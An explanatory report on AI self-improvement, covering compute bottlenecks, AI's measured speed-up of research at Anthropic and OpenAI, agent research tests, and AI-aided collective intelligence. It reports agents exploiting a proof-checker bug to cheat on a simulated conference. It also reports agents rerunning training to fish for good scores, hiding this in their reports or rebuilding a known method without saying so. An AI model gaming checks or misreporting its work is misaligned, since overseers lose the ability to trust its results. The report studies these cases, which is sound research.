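AI research needs both ideas and experiments, such as training a trial model to see if a new method works, and experiments use a lot of computing power. If AI supplied a million times as much thinking but the number of computers stayed the same, would research go much faster, or would most of the AI workers be waiting for results?

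That depends on how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Better researchers might choose experiments more carefully, or learn as much from smaller ones. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, thinking and experiments are substitutes, so plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, but if σ is below 1, they are complements and the scarcer one limits progress.

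Suppose thinking and experiments carry equal weight in the usual formula, and thinking increases a millionfold while experiments stay constant. Total research effort then rises about 250,000-fold if σ = 2, but slightly less than doubles if σ = 0.5.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for self-improvement on a fixed stock of computers. If σ is above 1, the earlier condition applies, and growth explodes when λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, growth explodes only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. They consider a negative β fairly implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

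One estimate of σ is based on the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies responded by using a lot more computing power per employee, that suggests computing power and employees are substitutes. The simplest version of the analysis gave σ = 2.58, well above 1.

In the second version, Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments near the size of the best models each company could afford, because testing an idea at a realistic scale takes more computing power as those models get larger. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

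So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, which is a serious problem because the method relies on changes in that number. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

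The disagreement is partly about whether better software would relieve the shortage. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered AI systems that repeatedly speed up the training of their successors. Faster training should also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. But in Whitfill and Wu's second version this doesn't help, because the same improvement lets developers build better models with the computers they have, and realistic experiments must grow to match.

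Small experiments could break this link. If researchers could reliably predict how a method would work in a large model from tests at a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. Such predictions are already possible in some cases, as Chan and colleagues note, and AI might improve them. The shortage would ease if AI kept improving them, but a one-off improvement would help only temporarily.

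Another response is that the stock of computers need not stay fixed. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two feedback loops to the usual model. Progress in one area of research helps others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

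But this doesn't refute Whitfill and Wu, who asked what software could do with the computers that already exist. It suggests that a shortage of computing power might delay an explosion until industry built enough chip factories and power stations, which takes years. Ord's point about generation times also applies to the singularity in the simulation.

AI companies could provide much better evidence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask them to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI workers. Someone could also give teams of AI researchers the same problem with different amounts of computing power, to see how much the extra computing helps.

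### Other things that could slow it down

Genewein and colleagues list seven possible frictions on the way from human-level AI to superintelligence, including research getting harder and the cost of ever more computing power. They don't claim to know which would slow progress and which could stop it.

Training data could run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. Naively training models on their own output can make them worse, but training on such output works better where a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, because developers can keep the successful attempts.

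Resources could also run short, since more computing power requires money, chips, energy and suitable sites. Adding chips doesn't always increase speed in proportion, because moving data between them can take longer than the calculations. But AI that earns more money can pay for more computers, and better software needs fewer of them.

Today's neural networks may be the wrong kind of system. Genewein and colleagues describe one version of this worry as an "abstraction barrier". A modern AI trained on as much text as today, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton, seems unlikely to reach general relativity, since it would have no concept of calculus or electromagnetism. If AI can't form such concepts by itself, its progress may depend on slow experiments in the physical world. This is only a thought experiment, though, and people who started with pre-Newtonian science also took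 centuries to reach relativity.

People could also slow AI down deliberately, perhaps after a serious accident. For example, governments could limit how much capabilities may increase within a given period. But competition between companies and countries discourages them from slowing down, and a limit in one country might just move the work to another.

### Judging systems that are better than their judges

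The evaluation problem may be the hardest of the seven to get around. Self-improvement requires a way to tell whether a new system is better than the old one. While AI is below human level, developers can compare its answers with experts' answers. Once it is well above that level, experts may be unable to tell which of two answers is better, or may take too long to do so.

Automatic tests are faster, but an AI can learn to get high scores without doing what the tests are meant to measure. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study by Davide Paglieri and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread to other agents. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but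 they had no power to stop the cheating. If developers had used the scores to choose or train the next generation of agents, they would have rewarded cheating.

This could happen in any self-improvement loop, and more capable systems would probably be better at finding such flaws. Progress might then stall, or the scores might keep rising without the AI becoming more useful. Using human judges more often would help only as long as they could keep up and understand what they were judging.

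Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could have AI create the tests, for instance by making one system set problems for another or by making systems compete. They also suggest judging AI by its success at open-ended goals, such as making scientific discoveries. Such success would be more convincing, but it is rare and may take a long time to confirm. In Ord's terms, the wait would set a minimum generation time.

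*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) assumes that people have to specify and check a constant share of the work on a project. If that share is 10%, and the rest has to wait for it, AI can make the whole project at most ten times as fast, however good it is. The assumption may well fail, as Liang acknowledges. Computer-checked proofs and software tests already remove much of the human checking, and an AI that learned during a task might need fewer instructions.

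Self-improvement may therefore go much further in some areas than in others. Researchers can fairly easily measure whether a new method trains the same model with less computing power, but it is much harder to tell whether a model has better judgement about politics or medicine. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could rapidly get better at the narrow skills that AI research rewards without improving as much at most other work. If some parts of AI research turned out to need those other abilities too, self-improvement itself would slow down.

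## How much is AI already improving AI?

AI is already speeding up AI research in at least one leading company, though people still direct the work. The best evidence comes from inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. But when two research groups gave AI agents a whole research project to do by themselves, the agents did the engineering well and the research badly.

### A doubling at Anthropic

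Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, to study how much AI was speeding up its research. In the eleven weeks to the end of October, METR's staff interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

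The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The result depends on which data are used and how they are analyzed. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public can't use yet. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could still argue that the pace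 jumped once in the spring and was otherwise unchanged.

METR lists reasons the estimate might be too high or too low. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on everything else. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice. METR's own team disagreed about how to read the evidence, though most of those who worked on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

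The public can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. The doubling is therefore best treated as the opinion of well-informed outsiders, with one published measurement to support it.

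Anthropic has reasons to prefer both a high and a low figure for how much AI speeds up its research. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like rapid progress, but a high figure could cross the early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration in its safety policy. In the public version of its August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that the company had passed that level. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its review of the report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

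### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. On the simplest reading, if progress is now twice as fast as before, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It is much less sure of the 80% estimate, and thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

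Researchers also use computing power for experiments, and Anthropic may have expanded that a great deal. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it had every reason to. If AI lets researchers think of and code twice as many experiments, the company will want to run twice as many. Tadepalli uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

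software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour, including AI's contribution, and C is the computing power available for research. Doubling L alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast. Doubling both makes it twice as fast, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of that speedup and computing power for 45%. If METR's 80% combines both effects in these proportions, AI accounts for 44 percentage points and the extra computing power for 36.

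This calculation estimates what Anthropic should have done, since the public doesn't know how much computing power it moved into research. If chips were scarce, Anthropic may have added less than the model assumes, and AI would deserve more of the credit for the speedup. AI arguably also deserves credit for the extra experiments, because nobody would have wanted to run them without it. That is a fair explanation of why progress sped up, but the distinction between better AI and more computing power still matters for future self-improvement, because a company can't double its computers as easily as it can switch to a better model.

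Employees' estimates are far higher than METR's. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, when METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it also criticized a staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

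In Greenblatt's model, a 12-fold rise in research labour with computing power fixed would make progress nearly four times as fast, which is outside METR's range. Doubling the pace in the model would take about 3.5 times as much labour, which is also the guess in a METR note from July 2026. It is hard to believe that Anthropic's staff are 12 times as productive at all of their work, though they may well be several times as productive at some of it.

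### What the companies report about themselves

AI companies publish many other figures about AI's part in their work. They have a commercial interest in these figures, and outsiders can rarely check them.

Anthropic reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems, and that a typical engineer there now adds eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited these claims, which Anthropic published days after filing to go public. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. More code can mean longer code, or code for projects that weren't worth doing before. METR adds in its July note that some people may produce code with AI simply because it is fun.

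Another of Anthropic's figures is stronger evidence. The company regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Speed is easy to measure and slow training code wastes computing time, so this is a direct example of AI improving the process that produces AI. But this kind of task suits AI best, because the model can try a change, time it and try again.

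OpenAI's *Research acceleration* is more informative about what AI can't do. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to its research.

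Even a 46% success rate can be very useful if a person checks each result and redoes the failures, but it is much less useful without that person. Suppose a project consists of ten such tasks, all of which must succeed, and success on one doesn't affect the others. An agent working without help would have less than a one in 2,000 chance of completing all ten. This estimate is too pessimistic, because real agents can notice some mistakes and try again, but it shows why AI can speed up a research team long before it can replace one.

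OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are opinions too, but asking people to weigh AI against something they value is probably better than asking how many times faster they feel.

### Could an agent rediscover a recent invention?

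*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could come up with a new idea and make it work. The agents had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. The two main models in the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper during training. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

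Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO. On a generous count, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting method. But Sol's method made training much slower. At similar training times, counting only changes that the rules allowed, it achieved 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from methods that Sol already had access to. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

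Both models wrote reports that made their results look better than they were. They had repeated almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Human researchers had to check everything, which reduces the benefit of having an agent do the work.

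Epoch then tried newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying so. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short of the original result when Epoch gave it the paper to read. Even agents that had the idea couldn't make it work as well as its inventors had, so a lack of ideas was evidently not the only problem.

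One test with one target can't establish much. SDPO was already a successful invention, and a human team with the same budget might also have failed to match it. Fable 5's score is a poor guide to what Anthropic can do internally, because the company deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. Owen and Bye also stress that the models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

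### Could an agent write a good research paper?

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a less definite task, with no score to improve. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the "personas" that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model have changed from what was expected. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results.

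They rejected both papers. On the conference's six-point scale, the personas paper got 2 and the other got 1. One reviewer called the choice of experiments "bizarre". The other reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal could work.

Both reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own first hypotheses. But the agents tested these on small or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as the results were disappointing. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents then spent days refining a weak result, and they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

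Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts many times and found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better design. Developers might be able to fix this quickly by using AI reviewers to train better AI researchers, but both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers could recognise a good one.

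The agents did much better at the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the only technical problem they needed human help with was a bug in the software that ran them. Kirgis and colleagues had asked twelve collaborators for predictions before the test. Nine of the eleven who answered the question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors that they couldn't resolve. Ten of the twelve correctly predicted that the agents would take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid, and the collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a paper good enough for a weak acceptance was 30%.

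Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge their study's limits. It covers two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team published the reviews and most of the working records so that others could check their interpretation. They repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. That agent found more realistic data, but it used its whole budget in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

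### Why both findings can be true

METR measured how fast a company improves its models when skilled people work with AI, while the other two studies measured what AI can do without those people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and that it makes few important contributions entirely on its own. The staff can choose a promising question, hand the coding to an agent and notice when a result is too good to be true. The agents in the other two studies had to do all of this themselves, and they were worst at the parts that Anthropic's researchers still do.

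A large gain on part of the work can produce a modest gain overall. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 60 on writing code and running experiments and 40 on choosing questions and interpreting results. If AI makes the first part 12 times as fast, that part takes five days. The project then takes 45 days, so it is a little over twice as fast. To speed the project up much more, AI would also have to help with choosing questions and interpreting results.

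The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than producing ideas. Most thought that AI able to pass the engineering tests of the time would speed up their field significantly. AI's recent results in mathematics took more than routine engineering, but they mostly answered questions that people had already posed.

Nobody knows how much open-ended judgement is needed to build better AI, and Kirgis and colleagues note that this limits what their results imply. Much of AI development consists of raising a score, such as the speed of training or the share of programming problems a model solves. An agent that can run thousands of experiments may not need to be good at choosing them if a computer can identify the best results. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark concedes in his newsletter, Import AI, that there is little evidence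 of AI having the insights that change a field, but argues that better engineering alone would bring major changes.

Picking winners by score alone would have failed in Epoch's test, though, because the agents used chance to raise their scores. People caught those false gains, but catching them will get harder as agents produce more results to check.

### A loop that still runs through people

Observers disagree widely about what happens next. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's data that Claude could lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed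 several times during the study. It also saw some signs that AI will soon contribute more on its own.

Todd's extrapolation assumes that agents' judgement will improve about as steadily as their engineering has. That could happen, and the agents in both tests are already out of date. But faster research is not yet a self-sustaining loop while people direct it and buy more computers. A single doubling is also little evidence about the growth exponent.

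Stronger evidence would be progress that kept accelerating while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. Only the companies have the data to show this, and Anthropic has promised to publish its own analysis. Outsiders can look for earlier signs in Epoch AI's ratings, which score from 0 to 5 how far AI automates each of more than sixty AI research tasks. If the ratings for choosing questions and judging results began to catch up with those for writing code, AI would be taking over work that people now do.

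## How could AI linked to billions of people raise collective intelligence?

AI could make people better at solving problems together, mainly by helping them use what others already know. The case for this has five steps:

1. People can do most of what they do only because they share knowledge and divide up work.
2. Groups still use only part of what their members know, because that knowledge is costly to find, translate, combine and remember.
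3. AI lowers these costs for everyone it reaches.
4. Small gains for billions of people add up, and some of them feed back into the knowledge that everyone shares.
5. So AI linked to billions of people could make humanity much better at solving problems.

None of this requires human-level AI. A program that only translated well and knew who had already solved which problem would be a start.

### Abilities that belong to groups

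*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) gives the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what they did for the wider economy. The system he worked in could do things that he couldn't. Language had already allowed each generation to build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could.

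*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes two sources of collective intelligence. Cultural learning preserves knowledge from one generation to the next, so it can accumulate. Division of labour lets people specialise in work that complements other people's. AI could strengthen both by teaching people what others have discovered and by helping specialists in different fields understand each other.

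### The cost of using what others know

Members of a community know different things. They often find it easier to remember who knows something than to remember the thing itself, so they ask that person. *SEAM* (2026), which proposes a shared AI memory for communities, explains that psychologists call this transactive memory. It works well in an office of ten people. In a company of 50,000, people often don't know whom to ask, and the right person may be on another continent and speak a different language.

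If AI helped people find and understand each other's solutions faster, it would speed up existing exchanges of knowledge and make many small new ones worthwhile. Suppose a stranger's solution to a problem would save someone an hour but takes two hours to find and understand. It isn't worth looking for, however many people have already solved the problem. If AI cuts that time to five minutes, the person gains 55 minutes.

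If a billion people each saved ten minutes a day, they would save about 167 million hours, which is the daily work of 21 million full-time employees. But this is only addition, and a billion people who write emails faster are not collectively smarter. The gain becomes collective when one person's result helps others produce more. Suppose each result that someone shares leads, on average, to b further shared results. The total from one initial result is then

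1 + b + b² + b³ + … = 1 / (1 − b)

Suppose each result directly leads to b new results on average. With b = 0.5, one result eventually becomes two, counting the original. If AI made results so much easier to find and write up that b rose to 0.9, the total would be ten. Nobody has measured b, and AI could also lower it, for instance if people asked a chatbot privately and stopped publishing their answers.

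Much useful knowledge never gets written down. *SEAM* describes a system called CHOIR, which turns the messages that members of a research lab already send each other into a memory that a chatbot can draw on, so nobody has to write documentation. *Hivemind* (2026) proposes something similar for organisations, in which an AI records traces of what people know as they work with it, such as why they made a decision or what they learned from a failure. According to the paper, this method cannot capture bodily skills, such as a surgeon's feel for tissue, or knowledge that only a group as a whole holds.

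### Memory, attention and reasoning

When working together takes less effort, a group benefits in different ways at different points in its work. *Understanding Collective Intelligence* presents a model in which a group needs a memory system to track who knows what, an attention system to track who is doing what, and a reasoning system through which members agree on goals. A team at Carnegie Mellon University has begun to apply the model to the relatives, neighbours and professionals who care for an elderly person at home. *Woolley and Team Explore AI's Potential for Enhancing Teams' Collective Intelligence* (DeJeu and Woolley, 2025) describes a test of an app with an AI agent that helps these carers coordinate. It gives no results, so the following case is only an illustration.

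An AI could improve a group's collective memory by combining what its members know separately. For example, a daughter, a neighbour and a visiting nurse look after an 84-year-old woman who lives alone. On Monday the nurse starts her on a new blood pressure tablet, and on Wednesday the neighbour notices that she is dizzy when she stands up. The daughter remembers that a similar drug once made her mother fall. None of them knows enough to worry, but the three facts together are a good reason to call the doctor. An AI that collected a short note from each of them could connect the facts.

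The carers also have to divide their attention. Without coordination, two of them may collect the same prescription while nobody visits on Thursday. The AI could notice this and ask the neighbour to visit that day and watch for dizziness.

Reasoning is harder to help with. The daughter wants her mother to move into a care home, her mother wants to stay, and the nurse thinks handrails would make the house safe enough. The AI could set out what each of them wants, find evidence about falls, and show where they still disagree. But they have to decide for themselves how much risk is worth taking for the mother's independence, because the AI can't discover that from their notes.

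DeJeu and Woolley warn that AI tools can be wrong, and that team members may rely on them so much that they stop talking to each other. In this case, the daughter might read the daily summary and stop ringing the neighbour, who would have told her something that wasn't in the notes.

Others hope to do the same for whole communities. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a proposal by Anna De Liddo and colleagues in which AI helps citizens keep track of arguments, evidence and unresolved tensions, and makes the trade-offs in a decision easier to see. Cui and Yasseri point out that AI can also match members of a large crowd to suitable tasks and merge similar proposals. Memory and attention probably scale up more easily than reasoning, since a search index can cover a billion people but that many people can't negotiate a common goal together.

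### Do groups have a general intelligence?

If groups differ in a general ability, a tool that raised it would help them with many kinds of problems. The main evidence for such an ability, called the c-factor, comes from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (Woolley, Chabris and colleagues, 2010), which reports tests of 699 people across two studies.

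In the first study, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiation over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. A single factor accounted for 43% of the variation in scores, within the 30–50% that the first factor typically accounts for in intelligence tests for individuals. The next factor accounted for only 18%. A group's score on the first factor also predicted how well it then played draughts against a computer, with a correlation of 0.52, but its members' average intelligence did not significantly predict how well it played.

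The second study, with 152 groups of two to five people, gave almost the same result. Its last task was architectural design. More intelligent people did better at this task when they worked alone, but groups with more intelligent members did not do significantly better than other groups.

Woolley and colleagues then looked for characteristics that went with a high c-factor:

| Characteristic of the group | Correlation with the c-factor |
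|---|---|
| Unequal speaking turns | −0.41 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Intelligence of the most intelligent member | 0.19 |
| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |

Women scored higher on the test of social sensitivity, which seems to explain most of their effect on the c-factor. The figure for speaking turns comes only from groups whose members wore badges that recorded who was talking. Group cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict the c-factor. The largest correlation in the table explains less than 20% of the variation.

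Other researchers have had trouble repeating these results. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies with 19 separate samples. Every attempt that involved Woolley or her collaborators found the c-factor, and every independent attempt failed at least in part. The c-factor had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on other group tasks, compared with 0.06 for members' average intelligence. But the 0.06 figure is based on only five samples, and earlier reviews of the wider literature had put it at 0.28. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

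A larger analysis, *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024), in *High-performing teams*, object that the analysis covered only the original team's studies. In their test of 29 student groups, two factors fitted the data better than one.

Results also conflict for groups that work by computer, as most people linked by AI would. *Not As Smart As We Think* (Barlow and Dennis, 2016) found no c-factor in such groups. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, by the original team, found one in groups that communicated only by text. The factor accounted for 41% of the variation in those groups, compared with 49% in groups that met in person.

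Individual intelligence may matter more than the 2010 results suggested. In *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues tested 105 pairs of people on reasoning problems with one right answer. The members' own intelligence correlated at 0.65 with the pair's collective intelligence. Social sensitivity helped somewhat, but equal speaking turns made no significant difference. These tasks resemble ordinary intelligence tests, though, so it is unsurprising that people who are good at such tests did well on them in pairs. Negotiation or planning tasks might give a different result.

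It is therefore unproven that groups have a single general ability, but the argument for AI only requires that groups can do better with the same members. The 2021 analysis found that how members worked together predicted collective intelligence best, with individual skill second. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) reports that a model with separate factors for memory, attention and reasoning fits data from 22 studies better than the alternatives, especially for groups with time to develop. That would give designers three abilities to improve instead of one, but the paper has the same number of studies, people and groups as the 2021 analysis, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. If Blanchard and colleagues are right about individual ability, giving each member a clever AI assistant could help too.

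A bigger gap is that the groups in Rowe, Hattie and Hester's review had two to six members, and nobody has a comparable test for a network of a billion people. Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, ask how anyone could tell whether a system of hundreds of interactions between people and machines was collectively intelligent, even if the technology clearly helped each person in it.

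### From the world brain to societies of agents

The idea of a worldwide intelligence is older than the internet. In 1938 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined a "World Brain" that would make the whole of human memory available to everyone, with copies in many countries to protect it from disaster. Engelbart's 1962 programme added a method for achieving this, using each improvement in people's tools and working methods to make the next one.

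In the 1990s, Francis Heylighen and Ben Goertzel wrote of a "global brain". Supporters expected the internet to link its users into a single system, like a nervous system for the planet. The philosopher Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, calls this older view utopian because its supporters did not foresee social media bubbles or the difficulty of making AI do what people want. In his 2014 book, Bostrom more modestly proposed better networks and organisations as one possible path to a collective superintelligence.

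Evans and colleagues, who work at Google, expect the next intelligence explosion to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising minds, not from better individual brains. They regard the usual picture of a single machine that improves itself as almost certainly wrong.

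They also see a kind of society inside individual AI systems. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in models such as DeepSeek-R1 this text often reads like a debate between voices that question and correct one another. Evans and colleagues report that the debate accounts for these models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Such debate also becomes more common when developers reward a model only for correct answers.

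The historical pattern is a weaker guide than Evans and colleagues suggest. Past leaps had to come from social organisation partly because nobody could redesign a brain, whereas developers redesign AI all the time. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 supports the idea that good reasoning works like a discussion, but if one machine can hold that discussion by itself, the society may not need many people. Evans and colleagues insist that people will keep a role, and they propose institutions to secure it. But by their own numbers, people would be a small minority of the minds involved, so the intelligence of such a society could be quite different from humanity's collective intelligence.

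The economist Glen Weyl argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk reported in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, since they can do things that individuals can't do alone. Bostrom's 1998 definition excluded such groups. Including them leads Weyl to think that AI built apart from people is dangerous, because it lacks their feedback, and less useful, because it isn't part of how they work.

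His model is Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing in which workers receive carefully chosen information about the whole production process to help them improve their own step. Managers can't teach everyone everything, so they have to guess what will be most useful to each worker. AI could make that choice separately for every worker and keep revising it, which is one way it might make knowledge easier to share.

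### Is more intelligence good for the world?

In *The World Needs More Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that growing knowledge and education have driven much of civilisation's progress over the centuries. Human intelligence is expensive because it takes years to raise and train a doctor or a tutor. If AI makes such expertise cheap, far more people can afford it. Ng grants that people can use intelligence for bad purposes, and that society must deal with lost jobs and share out the new wealth.

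Ng's historical point is somewhat persuasive, since it is hard to imagine modern medicine or sanitation without educated people. But he defines intelligence as the ability to apply skills and knowledge "to make good decisions", and his argument depends on what "good" means. If a good decision is one that serves the decision-maker's goals, a successful fraudster makes good decisions too. If it is one that benefits everyone, more intelligence is good almost by definition, but then it isn't clear that AI supplies that kind of intelligence. A cheap AI doctor certainly helps people who want to get well, but this doesn't tell us whether better knowledge also makes people treat each other better.

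### Connection is not coordination

Technology has already connected billions of people, with mixed results. Brookings' *The most important question when designing AI* (2024) says the algorithms behind social media feeds, gig work and online marketplaces have arguably done more to isolate, radicalise and exploit people than to make them collectively intelligent. It recommends AI that helps a whole group work together rather than an assistant that helps one member.

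Weyl's idea of common knowledge shows why the difference matters. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose 1,000 residents are considering a flood defence that will work only if at least 600 of them help, and 700 are willing to help if enough others do. If an AI privately convinced each of the 700 that the plan is sound, they might all still stay at home, because none of them would know that the others were willing. Publishing a list of their names would solve the problem without giving anyone new information about floods.

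Billions of private conversations with AI could therefore make people better informed without making them better at acting together. Designers can address this with tools like Polis, which Weyl cites and Taiwan's government has used. Polis groups people's views into clusters and shows where apparently opposed camps agree. But step 3 of the argument holds only if AI helps people learn about each other as well as about the world.

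### Whose intelligence would it be?

A network can become more intelligent without its members becoming more intelligent. The Sumerian scribe's accounting system, for example, could do more than he could, and he did not understand it. Schneider compares people in a global brain to ants, which have no idea how their colony works.

Schneider argues that many people are already joining such a system, or soon will be. She expects that AI will keep improving, that at least one very capable system will spread across the world's main apps and search engines, and that people will be connected to it in both directions. A phone already provides this kind of connection, as brain implants would. Someone who scrolls through a social media feed sends it information with every click, and the feed affects what they believe. She isn't sure that a global brain exists yet, but she expects one within five to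 ten years unless something unforeseen happens.

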